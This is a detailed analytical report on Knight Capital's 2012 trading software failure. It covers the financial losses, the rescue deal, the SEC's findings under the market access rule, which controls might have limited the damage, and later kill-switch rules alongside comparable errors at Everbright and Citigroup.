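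No source explains the extra $21.1 million. The August figure was an approximation from the day after the accident, so the difference may have emerged when Knight finished its accounts. Legal fees or compensation to customers are less likely explanations, because the SEC attributed the full $460 million to the unwanted positions.

Wagner, in an Associated Press article, also attributes Knight's $764.3 million loss for the quarter to the fault. That overstates the cost of the trades, which accounted for $2.46 of the quarterly loss of $6.30 a share. Another $0.76 came from a $143 million charge for the damage to Knight's brand and competitive position. The remaining $3.08, almost half, came mostly from other one-time items that the article does not list.

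The $2.46 per share is also too low to account for the full $461.1 million. Dividing the quarterly loss by the loss per share gives about 121 million shares, and $2.46 on each comes to only $298 million. Tax probably explains the difference. A company can usually deduct a trading loss from its taxable profits, and the gap of about 35% matches the main US corporate tax rate at the time. If so, Knight expected to recover about a third of the loss through lower taxes, and the government bore that part.

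### Why the loss threatened the firm

According to Bloomberg, the $440 million loss was almost four times Knight's 2011 profit of $115.2 million, more than the $365 million of cash it held at the end of June, and about 40% of its book value (its assets minus its debts). That implies a book value of about $1.1 billion, so Knight still had more assets than debts after the loss. But the gross value of the accidental positions was about six times Knight's book value while it held them.

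Knight was in more immediate danger of running out of liquid assets. A broker-dealer must hold enough net capital, a cushion of assets it can quickly turn into cash. Knight said on 2 August that its broker-dealer subsidiaries met their capital requirements, but the SEC later found that the accident had caused "significant net capital problems". The SEC's finding is the better evidence, though both statements could be true if the problems had eased once Knight sold the positions.

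Knight also depended on customers who could leave immediately. Scottrade, an online broker, had sent Knight 41% of its market orders for NYSE securities in the second quarter, and Fidelity sent Knight about a third of its orders. The day after Knight told customers to go elsewhere, Vanguard, E*Trade and Scottrade were still not sending it share orders, and TD Ameritrade was running tests before returning. A broker that sends an order to a failing firm risks a trade that never settles, so doubts about Knight's survival gave customers a reason to stay away, which made the firm more likely to fail.

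Matthew Heinz, an analyst at Stifel Nicolaus, told Bloomberg on 2 August that Knight would struggle to survive much more than a week without a buyer. Robert Rutschow of the brokerage CLSA warned that Knight might break the conditions of its loans. Selling the firm also carried a risk, because investors who held $375 million of its convertible notes could then demand repayment.

Emergency financing kept Knight open on Friday 3 August, and TD Ameritrade and Scottrade began sending it orders again. Knight then had the weekend to find a permanent solution.

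### The rescue and its cost to shareholders

Knight's shareholders bore most of the damage. The table shows the value of 1,000 shares held since before the accident, using prices reported by the Associated Press and by Silver-Greenberg and colleagues.

| Date in 2012 | Price | Value of 1,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | $10.33 | $10,330 |
| 2 August | $2.58 | $2,580 |
| 3 August | $4.05 | $4,050 |
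| 17 October | $2.64 | $2,640 |
| 28 November (afternoon) | $3.40 | $3,400 |

Knight's market value fell 75% in two days, from about $1 billion to $253 million. The drop of roughly $760 million was far more than the $460 million trading loss. Investors were presumably also allowing for lost customers, a possible bankruptcy and the price of any rescue.

Six firms agreed to invest $400 million in Knight: the investment banks Jefferies, Stephens and Stifel Nicolaus, the private equity firm Blackstone, the broker TD Ameritrade and the high-speed trading firm Getco. In return they received preferred shares that paid 2% a year and were convertible into ordinary shares at $1.50 each. According to A-Team Insight, Jefferies designed the deal, and Getco took over Knight's market-making role on the NYSE until the deal closed.

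Converting all the preferred shares would create about 267 million new ordinary shares, on top of the roughly 98 million that already existed. The rescuers would then own 73% of Knight, and someone who had owned 1% would own 0.27%. Practical Stock Investing reasoned that if the $400 million roughly replaced the money lost, a $10 stock divided into four times as many shares should trade at about $2.50. The rescuers were buying at a 40% discount to that estimate.

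A listed company usually needs its shareholders' approval to sell so much of itself. Knight obtained an exception by telling the NYSE that its financial viability was at risk, the Associated Press reported in Lincoln Daily News. The existing shareholders, who lost most from the rescue, therefore had no vote on it. However, a vote would have taken time, and Knight probably had only days.

On 5 August Knight turned down another offer, a $500 million loan from Citadel, according to a Bloomberg News report summarised in ABI's *Knight Is Said to Have Spurned 500 Million Citadel Loan*. Citadel, a hedge fund company that competed with Knight in market making, would have received a minority stake in Knight and an interest in its currency-trading platform. Existing shareholders might have kept a larger part of the company with the loan, but Knight would have had to repay it. Citadel had also walked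 away from talks the day before, which may have made its offer look less dependable.

### Gains and losses outside Knight

Knight said that none of its customers had been hurt, and Joyce told Bloomberg that "we did not harm individual investors". This may be true of the customers behind the 212 orders, since the extra shares went into Knight's own account, but Knight's orders gave some other people who traded that morning worse prices.

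Harley-Davidson, for example, fell from $43.23 to $37.84. Suppose an investor had a stop-loss order at $40, an instruction to sell if the price fell to that level. The investor would have sold at about $40 or less. If the price then returned to $43.23, the investor would have lost about $3.23 or more a share, and the buyer would have gained the same amount. Abercrombie & Fitch jumped from $33.80 to $36.75, so anyone who happened to sell at the top received an extra $2.95 a share.

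Themis Trading's *The Markets Are Totally Fine. Really* (2012) disputed the claim that only Knight lost money, citing stop-loss orders. It also reported that spreads widened on exchange-traded funds on 1 and 2 August, especially the less heavily traded ones. Knight was a leading market maker in many of these funds, so investors may have paid more to trade them even after the faulty orders stopped. Themis's broader claim, that everyone who traded any stock in those 45 minutes was affected, goes further than the SEC's findings.

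Nobody has calculated these investors' total gains and losses. Much of Knight's $460 million must have gone to the traders on the other side, who sold to it at high prices or bought from it at low ones. Practical Stock Investing described rival market makers supplying Wizzard shares to Knight as the price kept rising. Goldman may also have gained, depending on the discount it received on the shares and the price at which it later sold them.

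### From Knight to Virtu

Knight stayed in business after the rescue but was weaker. *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (Gandel, 2012) reported that trading on Knight Match, a system popular with high-speed traders, fell sharply in August. Without the one-time costs, Knight would have earned a penny a share in the third quarter, half of what analysts expected.

In November, Getco offered to buy the company it had helped rescue. Associated Press' *Knight Capital jumps on Getco buyout offer* (2012) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Virtu Financial, another high-speed trading firm, was preparing a rival cash bid. Knight accepted Getco's offer in December, at $3.75 a share in cash and stock. That was two and a half times what the rescuers had paid, so they made a large profit in under a year, though they had risked losing their whole investment if Knight failed. The deal left shareholders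 who had held on since July with 64% less than their shares had been worth before the accident (both figures are calculated from share prices).

The merger closed on 1 July 2013 and created KCG Holdings. Joyce, who had remained Knight's chief executive through the accident and the rescue, became KCG's executive chairman. He resigned two days after the merger, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown*. Daniel Coleman ran KCG, and Getco's co-founder Stephen Schuler became its non-executive chairman. KCG owned Knight by the time the SEC fined Knight $12 million that October. In July 2017, Virtu bought KCG for about $1.4 billion.

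## What did the SEC find, and would the missing controls have prevented the loss?

In October 2013, the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. It found that Knight had broken the rule in six ways. Knight lacked a check on the orders leaving SMARS and an automatic limit on the firm's exposure, either of which could have cut off Power Peg even if no one had noticed the fault. A second technician, monitored emails or a rule for disconnecting could also have reduced the loss, but only if the people involved had done their jobs well.

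### Why the SEC adopted the rule

The SEC wrote Rule 15c3-5 mainly because some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. In the riskiest version, called naked access, no software at the broker checked the orders first, although the broker was legally responsible for every trade. The SEC cited an estimate that naked access made up 38% of US share trading. A brokerage that commented on the proposal gave a range of 10% to 38%.

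Mistakes by single firms had also moved prices sharply. On 30 September 2008, Google's shares fell by as much as 93% after one firm's erroneous orders reached an exchange. The SEC cited the flash crash of May 2010 as an example of how quickly prices could fall across the market, and adopted the rule in November 2010.

Knight's 212 orders passed through the firm's own systems, so they did not involve naked access. Some commenters wanted the SEC to exclude ordinary broking of this kind from the rule, and one called the broader version duplicative, unnecessary and costly. The SEC refused, arguing that a computer malfunction is a risk whenever a broker trades on an exchange, whether for itself or for a customer.

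The rule lets each broker choose limits that suit its business, as long as its controls are "reasonably designed". Those controls must reject orders that exceed a preset limit, fall outside set price or size ranges, or appear to duplicate another order.

Brokers disputed some requirements that bear directly on Knight's accident. A few said that duplicate orders were hard to define and that software might reject genuine orders that looked alike. The SEC kept the requirement to block duplicates but let brokers take account of each customer's trading patterns. Another commenter wanted to count only completed trades towards the capital limits. The SEC required brokers to count orders when they were sent, because exposure can build up very quickly, but let them discount orders that were unlikely to execute.

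Most of the rule did not apply to brokers that only pass an exchange's orders on to other venues, because another broker would already have checked those orders. But the SEC still required these brokers to block erroneous and duplicate orders, so that the routing itself would not add risk. SMARS likewise handled orders that other systems had already checked, so the SEC had recognised this type of danger 21 months before the accident.

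Most of the rule applied from 14 July 2011. The SEC delayed the requirement for credit and capital limits until 30 November, after three industry groups told it that many brokers did not yet have the necessary controls. When the accident happened, Knight had been subject to that requirement for eight months and to the rest of the rule for more than a year.

### What Knight lacked

The table sets out the six violations in the SEC's order.

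| What the rule required | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|
| Block erroneous and duplicate orders | No adequate check at the point where orders left SMARS |
| Block orders that exceed the firm's capital limit | No firm-wide limit linked to order entry |
| Keep a written description of the controls | An incomplete and partly inaccurate description |
| Have controls and procedures that manage the risks of market access | No adequate procedures for installing SMARS code, handling unused code or responding to incidents |
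| Review the controls at least once a year | Reviews that did not adequately consider a malfunction in SMARS |
| Have the chief executive certify compliance | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

The SEC found that SMARS's 9.5% price cap did not cover orders for the opening auction, such as the 212 in this case. If it had, it could have blocked some of the most extreme trades in the 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%.

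The faulty certificate, from March 2012, said that Knight had processes for complying with the rule. This is weaker than the statement the rule requires, because a firm can have such processes and still break the rule. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting error and that the chief executive believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar error, and they also believed that Knight complied. Correct wording would therefore probably have changed nothing on 1 August, because the same people would have signed it in good faith.

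The SEC also found that Knight had broken two rules on short selling. A broker must mark each sale as long or short, and before selling short it must borrow the shares or have good reason to believe that it can. Knight marked short sales as long and made no arrangements to borrow the shares. The SEC did not explain why the marks were wrong, but Power Peg may have copied them from the customers' orders. If a customer sells 500 shares that they own, "long" is correct for those 500 but not for any extra shares that Power Peg sells, because the customer never offered them.

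A working check on short sales could have reduced the damage considerably. In 2010 the SEC listed the marking and borrowing rules among the requirements a broker must meet before sending each order. The check would have had to compare each sale with the shares available, because software that only read the mark would have let the orders through. Short positions made up 47% of Knight's accidental gross position (arithmetic), so such a check might have blocked nearly half of it.

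The $12 million penalty was about 2.6% of the loss, or roughly what the fault cost Knight every 70 seconds (both figures are calculated for this report). Knight had to pay the penalty to the US Treasury, so the money did not compensate investors who had traded at worse prices. The SEC called the violations "willful", which in securities law means only that a firm knew what it was doing; it need not have known that it was breaking a rule.

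Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review software development for all its critical systems, code installation, routers, capital limits and incident response. Knight could propose alternatives to the consultant's recommendations, but if the two could not agree, it had to accept the original recommendations. It could not dismiss the consultant without approval from the SEC's staff.

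### How the reviews missed SMARS

Before the rule took effect, staff from Knight's compliance, business and technology departments listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that Knight complied with the rule. The SEC found that the staff had considered neither what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned nor the fact that PMON, the firm's monitoring tool, could not block an order.

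Reviewers cannot find a missing control by checking a list of existing ones. The checks in the customer interface and the order management system would have passed this kind of review, and so would the price cap in SMARS. To find the gap, a reviewer had to start from a failure, such as SMARS sending the same child order a thousand times, and ask what would stop it. The earlier checks would already have approved the parent order, the price cap would not block child orders at reasonable prices, and PMON would only display the result.

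A reviewer could have worked this out without knowing that Power Peg existed. Daniel Hawke, who headed the SEC's market abuse unit, said brokers should ask, for every component, what would happen if it malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

The SEC's guidance may have encouraged the narrower approach. When it adopted the rule, the SEC wrote that brokers' existing controls might "substantially" satisfy it in many cases, particularly for firms trading for themselves or as ordinary agents. The SEC also told brokers to make adjustments where necessary, but a compliance department that read the first statement had some reason to start by listing the controls it already had.

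Knight added written procedures for regular reviews in August 2011. Supervisory staff carried out the reviews, a senior manager approved them, and a compliance analyst checked them twice a year. The SEC found that employees disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate a control or merely confirm that it existed. The procedure for judging whether the controls were reasonable left out firm-wide capital limits and duplicate orders, the two subjects most relevant to Power Peg. Extra reviewers were unlikely to notice the omission if they checked only whether their colleagues had followed the procedure.

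The SEC found that staff conducting the reviews had to spend considerable time correcting the written description of Knight's controls before they could evaluate any of them. The September 2011 version omitted Knight's Electronic Trading Group, a major source of its orders. The January 2012 version covered parts of that group but left out the lead market making desk, which Knight did not add until July 2012.

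Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in an accident in October 2011. It had used test data to rehearse disaster recovery over a weekend, and one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate automated quotes when trading began on Monday morning.

Knight responded by restricting the system to market hours, making it stop quoting after an execution, and adding a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist. These were sensible steps to prevent the same accident, but they did not address SMARS. The SEC found that Knight had not broadly considered whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause.

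In October 2011, one of Knight's automated systems used test data as if it were real. In August 2012, another system kept trading because it did not register that its orders had been filled. In both cases, Knight lacked an independent check that could stop the results from reaching the market.

### What each control might have saved

Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman calculated in *Preventing Crashes* that Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, dividing the final loss by the 45 minutes. The table uses that average to estimate how much Knight would still have lost with each control in place. The real rate varied, and the estimates assume that everything else stayed the same.

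| Control | When it would have acted | What it needed from people | Loss remaining (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second technician | Before 1 August | Check the software on all eight servers | None if the check succeeded, $460 million if it failed |
| Monitored emails | 8:01 to 9:30 | Read an email, understand it and choose the right repair | None if staff succeeded, $460 million or more if they failed |
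| Comparison of orders in and out | At the first excess order | Design the check and set its tolerance beforehand | Close to zero |
| $2 million limit on the 33 Account, linked to order entry | After about 0.8 seconds | Set the limit beforehand | About $140,000 |
| Firm-wide limit of $5 billion (an invented figure) | After about nine minutes | Set the limit beforehand | About $90 million |
| Disconnection rule | After staff noticed the problem | Recognise the conditions and disconnect | $50 million at 9:35, $100 million at 9:40 |

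A second technician might have prevented the whole loss with a few minutes' work. But no review is certain to succeed, even with far more money behind it. Kitchen Soap cites evidence that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson gave to the SEC. In 1992 she led a review of the Space Shuttle's software, which NASA was spending $100 million a year to maintain, and her committee still found worrying gaps. Knight's problem was simpler, since a second technician would only have had to notice that one server had different software from the other seven.

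The emails required more judgement, since a reader who blamed the new software and removed it could have made the accident worse.

The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that entered it. This check would not have depended on anyone's judgement that morning, but Knight would have had to design it carefully. A check that simply added up the shares in all the child orders would have blocked the last child order in the earlier 1,000-share example, where SMARS correctly sent orders for 1,150 shares because one venue left 150 unfilled.

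A better check adds the shares already bought to those in orders still open. The table uses the same example and then adds a faulty order.

| Event | Shares bought | Shares in open orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMARS sends three child orders | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Venues fill 850 shares and cancel 150 | 850 | 0 | 850 |
| SMARS tries to send an order for 150 | 850 | 150 | 1,000, allow |
| The order for 150 fills | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
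| SMARS tries to send another order for 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100, block |

The check must get its count of completed trades from somewhere other than the faulty router, or it could fail to register those trades, as Power Peg did. Knight already had this information in another part of its order handling system.

Even a slightly slow check would have prevented almost all of the loss. If it had let through one extra child order of 100 shares for each of the 212 parent orders, Knight would have traded about 21,200 unwanted shares. At the average loss of $1.16 a share, that works out to a loss of roughly $25,000.

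The capital limit is harder to assess because the result depends on where the limit is set. Automatically enforcing the $2 million limit on the 33 Account would have stopped the orders almost at once. But the rule explicitly requires a limit for the firm as a whole, and brokers must add narrower limits only "where appropriate".

A firm-wide limit has to leave room for normal business. If Knight's gross position on the morning of 1 August was the same $3.71 billion as at the end of 2011, and its limit was $5 billion, Power Peg could have added another $1.29 billion before reaching it. At Power Peg's average rate, that would have taken about nine minutes and cost about $90 million. The limit would have been triggered somewhat sooner if it counted open orders as well as completed trades, as the SEC required, and later if the position figures were delayed, as they were in PMON.

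Once reached, a firm-wide limit could also have blocked Knight's legitimate orders. The SEC suggested that brokers might want an early warning as they approached a limit. At Knight, such a warning would have given people perhaps a few minutes to find which system was responsible before the limit stopped trading across the firm.

A disconnection rule would have saved less money, because it could not work until people noticed a problem. If staff had disconnected at 9:35, when the NYSE called, Knight would still have lost about $50 million, assuming it lost money at its average rate. The rule would also have had to let staff disconnect without first diagnosing the problem or holding a long meeting. The NYSE had an incident procedure in 2015 and still took 47 minutes to halt trading.

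Clearfield and colleagues argued that market makers are reluctant to stop trading when they suspect a malfunction because they fear punishment for breaching their duty to keep quoting prices. They wanted regulators to let firms stop without that fear. The argument is plausible, but there is no evidence that this fear delayed anyone at Knight.

Automatic controls cost little compared with the loss. In 2010 the SEC estimated that developing the technology would initially take a broker an average of 150 hours of its own work, or cost about $35,000 if the broker hired an outside firm. Two commenters thought this was far too low and estimated more than $1 million or $2 million a year. The SEC's average was low partly because it believed most brokers were already close to complying. Even at $2 million a year, the money Knight lost would have paid for 230 years of controls.

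### Did the SEC judge Knight in hindsight?

On Kitchen Soap, Allspaw warned engineers not to treat the SEC's order as an explanation of the accident or a guide to preventing another. He objected mainly to counterfactuals, statements about what people could or should have done. A technician did fail to update the eighth server, but saying so does not explain why he believed he had finished. People usually do what makes sense to them given their goals, their information and the other demands on their attention, so an investigator who wants to prevent a repeat has to find out what those were.

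Allspaw also accused people who read the SEC's order of showing outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result instead of by what people knew at the time. He asked whether Knight would seem equally careless if it had lost only $1,000. In his view, words such as "appropriate" and "reasonably designed" lead to this bias because a control seems reasonable until an accident happens, as Knight's would have on 31 July, the day before the loss.

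A reader signing as JC replied on Kitchen Soap that hindsight had little to do with it. The SEC had required pre-trade controls on market access in 2010, and Knight's router did not have them. JC argued that a router needed independent controls that could limit the damage, as well as good software practices.

Allspaw answered that the rule was "far from exact". He wrote that ten trading firms would give ten different answers about the appropriate limit, and that Knight still had to work out how to make its router safe. He also thought discussing the rule distracted from asking why Knight had ended up in that position.

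JC's reply is convincing for the capital limit and the check on duplicate orders. The rule named both, so the vagueness of "appropriate" does not excuse Knight here. Anyone who had asked on 31 July whether the software would block further orders once the 33 Account passed $2 million would have discovered that nothing enforced the account's limit.

Allspaw's objection is stronger for the second technician, the emails and the incident procedures, because the rule mentions none of them. The SEC relied on the general duty to have reasonably designed controls and procedures, which gives a firm much less idea of what it must do. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, pointed out that these findings resembled Regulation SCI, a set of requirements for trading technology. The SEC proposed that regulation only in March 2013, seven months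 after the accident, and the proposal would not have covered all brokers.

Knight also had little official guidance on how to interpret the rule. The SEC's short guide for small firms, *Rule 15c3-5*, mostly restates the rule's requirements. WilmerHale wrote in October 2013 that the SEC had issued no formal guidance, so brokers should study the Knight order to see how broadly the SEC read the rule. The SEC's staff did not publish *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* until April 2014.

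Knight had some warning that regulators would enforce the rule. The case against Knight was the SEC's first under the rule, but WilmerHale noted that Nasdaq had settled one with Jefferies in December 2011.

The October 2011 accident is a partial test of Allspaw's view that the size of a loss affects how people judge the decisions behind it. Knight lacked the same general controls then, but the SEC brought no case under the rule until after the much larger loss in 2012. This fits his view, but the SEC may not have known about the smaller accident at the time, and regulators have good reason to investigate large losses first.

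Allspaw also objected to the SEC's use of the October accident, because warnings are easy to pick out once people know what happened later. His objection is fair about the specific danger, since test data at a market making desk did not point to Power Peg. But the SEC's criticism was that Knight had fixed only one system. A firm can check whether its other systems have the same weakness without knowing where its next fault will occur.

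Allspaw's alternative of interviewing the people involved would also have limits. Richard Cook, whose ideas Allspaw cites in the post, noted in another comment on Kitchen Soap that laboratory studies find hindsight bias even in people who have been warned about it. He concluded that no account of an accident can be fully objective. Interviews at Knight could still have shown why the technician was confident in the installation and why the rollback looked promising.

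### Would more controls make accidents less likely?

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more general reason to doubt that a list of missing controls explains an accident. As Clearfield and colleagues summarise his account, some systems are so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody expects. If such a system is also tightly coupled, a failure in one part quickly affects the rest, and a trivial fault can become a disaster before the operators understand it.

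Knight's accident fits this description well. The reused flag, the old code and the missed server did harm only in combination, and the rollback was another unexpected interaction. SMARS sent the resulting orders to the market without pausing for anyone to examine them.

The account predicts that new controls will have mixed results. Each control is another part that can fail or interact badly with the others. The price cap in SMARS is a small example, because it did not cover orders for the opening auction, and those orders set off Power Peg. A new control can also block valid orders, and people who trust it may take fewer precautions themselves.

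But some controls loosen the coupling. A barrier that stops orders between the router and the exchange gives people time to investigate, because the fault can no longer add to the loss. Perrow's account is therefore a reason to prefer controls that stop orders over those that only give staff more information to interpret during an emergency. A disconnection rule also loosens the coupling, but only once someone uses it.

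The difficulty of tracking a router's orders is also a reason to prefer simple controls, even if they are less precise. JC's comment on Kitchen Soap noted that exchanges can reject cancellations, messages can arrive late, and a lost connection can cause a venue to replay old orders. A control that compares orders in and out has to handle all of these cases correctly for every parent order. A capital limit needs far less detail about each order and is probably easier to test, but it lets a larger loss build up before it acts. Using both would have protected Knight if one failed, provided they did not rely on the same faulty data.

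Clearfield and colleagues went further and described accidents in such markets as "unpredictable and unpreventable". The combination that started Power Peg would have been hard to predict, and Knight may not have been able to prevent every fault. But a capital limit could have kept this one from costing $460 million, because it works the same way whether the cause is old code, test data or a typing error, and nobody has to predict which.

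Their criticism of enforcement is more persuasive. They argued that a firm under threat of punishment tends to do the minimum and concentrate on the details of the regulator's order rather than the safety of all its systems. They offered no data for this, and the broad review by Knight's consultant was partly a safeguard against such a narrow response. But a competitor that read the order could easily have added a second technician and deleted its unused code without asking what else might go wrong. Knight had made the same kind of narrow repair after October 2011.

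As an alternative, Clearfield and colleagues proposed borrowing three practices from aviation: anonymous reports of errors and near misses, safety monitoring by the firms themselves, and independent investigations that do not lead to punishment. Reports of failed software installations could have warned other brokers about this type of fault even when nobody had lost money. But the October accident, which had cost $7.5 million, was already well known inside Knight. More reports would have helped only if someone had been assigned to check whether SMARS and the firm's other systems could fail similarly.

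## What controls were added afterwards, and how have they performed?

After Knight's accident, US regulators and exchanges concentrated on kill switches, which immediately stop a firm's orders. Two large trading errors since then, at Everbright Securities in Shanghai in 2013 and at Citigroup in London in 2022, give some idea of how well different controls work. Both ended much sooner than Knight's. Citigroup's automatic limits stopped most of a $444 billion mistake, but a trader dismissed the warnings and some of it reached the market.

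### The debate over kill switches

The SEC held a roundtable on market technology on 2 October 2012, two months after the accident (SEC, 2012). Kill switches dominated the discussion. *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) reported that nearly all the participants supported them, although some urged caution.

The main disagreement was over how simple a switch should be. According to *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association, Schapiro asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool would be better than an elaborate one. The panellists agreed that simplicity mattered but wanted several layers and thresholds so that the switch would not go off at the wrong time. In *It's Time to Get Serious About Software Testing, Says SEC Roundtable*, MacSweeney quotes Anna Ewing, Nasdaq's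 chief information officer, warning against treating the switch as a "big red easy button".

The panellists also wanted time for explanation before a kill switch took effect. At Knight, each minute of delay would have cost about $10 million on average. Layered thresholds could solve part of this problem. Passing a lower one could prompt a phone call, and passing a higher one could stop the orders whether or not anyone had answered.

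In addition to the roundtable, SEC examiners sent two batches of questionnaires about automated order systems to a sample of brokers, according to BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren't a "big red easy button"*. NICE Actimize's *Kill switches* (2013) reports that by mid-September 2013, SEC officials had asked the stock and options exchanges to create kill switches. They made the request at a meeting after a three-hour halt at Nasdaq that August. The halt began with a failure in the system that distributes prices, so a switch that cut off a faulty broker would not have prevented it.

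### How an exchange kill switch works

An exchange kill switch measures a broker's trading and shuts the broker out when the total passes a limit. A working group of exchanges, brokers and investment firms recommended kill switches to the SEC four days before the roundtable. One speaker at the roundtable described a version based on trading volume, according to Markets Media's *SEC Addresses Market Technology*. US exchanges now let a broker, or the firm that settles its trades, set limits of this kind.

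Suppose a broker normally trades up to $300 million a day on one exchange and sets a daily limit of $500 million. A faulty program starts buying, and the exchange adds each purchase to the day's total. When the total passes $500 million, the exchange rejects the broker's new orders and cancels any still waiting to trade. Completed trades stand, so the broker keeps the shares it has already bought.

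Such a switch would probably not have stopped Knight's orders if it had limited the net position to $1 billion, because Knight's accidental long and short positions were nearly equal in size. A $1 billion limit on the gross position would have stopped them after about seven minutes. But each exchange can monitor only its own trades. If SMARS had spread its orders evenly over five exchanges, the gross position on each would have taken about 34 minutes to reach $1 billion. Both times are calculated from the average rate of trading.

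A limit on the router would also have been more sensitive than one on the whole firm. Knight's normal trading averaged about $62 million a minute, and SMARS handled roughly a tenth of that, or $6 million. Power Peg added an average of $148 million a minute to the gross position, which was 24 times the router's normal trading but only 2.4 times the firm's. The figures for normal trading are averages over a full day, and the first minutes after the open are normally busier, so both multiples were probably smaller.

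An exchange's kill switch may not stop a faulty router from sending orders to other venues. When one venue failed to fill an order, SMARS normally sent it to another, and a faulty router could do the same when an exchange shuts it out. To prevent this, the broker needs its own kill switch at the point where orders leave the firm.

A stop can also leave a firm with half of a trade. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), describes an example at Citigroup in May 2018. A client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares in one company to Citigroup from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction, but they did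 not see the rejected sale until the auction had ended. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

That block was only a size limit, but a kill switch could cause the same problem on a larger scale. If a firm is buying shares and selling futures to offset the risk, a kill switch on the stock exchange stops only the share purchases. Staff then have to decide whether to stop the futures trades as well.

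### Rules for firms' own systems

The SEC adopted Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) in 2014. It sets technology standards for exchanges, clearing agencies (which settle trades) and certain large trading venues. The regulation does not cover firms just because they are brokers, so it would not have applied to SMARS.

In April 2023, the SEC proposed extending the regulation to a broader range of important market participants, according to LexBlog's *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules* (2025). It withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others. *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* (Swan and Appelman, 2025) notes that the SEC would have to publish a new proposal and invite comments again before it could make the change.

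The main US rule that makes a broker like Knight block its own faulty orders is still the market access rule, which already applied in 2012. In March 2015, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* recommended ways for firms to supervise algorithmic trading, including assessing risks across the firm and testing software before using it. The notice does not create a new legal duty to follow each recommendation, but FINRA's general rule on supervision is binding. FINRA accepts on its web page *Algorithmic Trading* that even a reasonable supervision programme may not prevent every failure.

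The EU's MiFID II rules for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6 and in force since January 2018, require firms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every venue where they trade. Cancelling orders alone would have done little at Knight, because many of Power Peg's orders traded almost at once and the router kept sending more. RTS 6 also requires a limit on how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy before it switches off, after which a designated member of staff must turn it back on. A working limit on each parent order could have stopped Power Peg without anyone having to understand the fault.

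Detailed rules have not prevented faults at the exchanges either. On 24 January 2023, the NYSE accidentally ran its main and backup trading systems at the same time. The main system treated the opening auctions for more than 2,800 securities as already finished, so the exchange never held them. Knight's software had the opposite fault, treating finished orders as unfinished. The SEC fined the NYSE $9 million in March 2026, according to Markets Media's *SEC Fines NYSE $9m for Opening Auction Glitch* (2026).

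### Everbright Securities, 2013

A year after Knight's accident, the Chinese broker Everbright Securities made a similar mistake. On 16 August 2013, it was looking for price differences between an exchange-traded fund and the shares the fund held. Before trading began, a reviewer had entered a limit of 80 million yuan for Everbright's trader that day. The trader sent three batches of orders, worth at most 5.5 million yuan in total.

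At 11:05:08 a.m., a faulty program began to generate unintended orders, and within two seconds it had produced 26,082 of them. Even a fast human response, of six seconds, would have been too slow. A second program should have checked the orders against the available money, but its check did not work properly for orders of this type. These details come from the company's own notice, as reported in Zhang's *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*, a Chinese teaching case on internal control failures.

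The orders were worth 23.4 billion yuan ($3.8 billion), about 290 times the trader's limit. Everbright bought 7.27 billion yuan of shares. According to *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (Cai, 2013), the Shanghai Composite Index rose 5.96% within three minutes and many investors bought too.

According to Beijing Review (2013), Everbright's president, Xu Haoming, said the system wrongly resent an order after failing to receive its usual feedback. If he was right, the fault closely resembled Power Peg's, because both programs kept trading without a record of what they had already done. The Chinese regulator was less specific, blaming "program call errors and quota control failure", according to WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*. Zhang cites press reports that investigators found someone had altered the order software that night, which is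 some reason for caution about the company's account.

According to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16*, the exchange's alarms went off after 11:05, and its staff identified Everbright's account at 11:06 and phoned the company at 11:07. The people they reached were out of the office or did not know enough to explain. Everbright said its trader had noticed the problem at about the same time, cancelled the orders and shut down the program. The headline of Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013) suggests a less orderly shutdown.

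Human action may have had little to do with the two-minute time. The program had generated the orders in two seconds, and they were of a type that traded immediately at the five best available prices and cancelled whatever was left. Much of the 16.1 billion yuan that did not trade may therefore have been cancelled automatically.

The exchange could not easily have blocked the orders itself, because each one was within the price and size limits. It pointed out that 7 billion yuan of purchases from Everbright would look much the same as 100,000 of the firm's customers each buying 70,000 yuan of shares. The firm's own orders and its customers' orders reached the exchange through the same machines, and the exchange could not tell them apart before they traded.

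The Shanghai exchange distinguished price errors from quantity errors, which are harder to recognise. It classed Everbright's error as a quantity error and Knight's as a price error, because Knight had bought high and sold low. The classification of Knight's error is doubtful, because the underlying error was in the number of orders.

Chinese rules did not allow investors to sell shares on the day they bought them, so Everbright exchanged some of the shares it had bought for fund units, which it could sell, and bet against the market with index futures. Its internal rules required traders to offset their risk after a system failure. But it did most of this before it announced the error at 14:19, while other investors still did not know why the market had risen. It had told the exchange at noon that its trading system might be at fault, but at 12:42, according to Zhang, a company official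 publicly denied the reports of a mistake.

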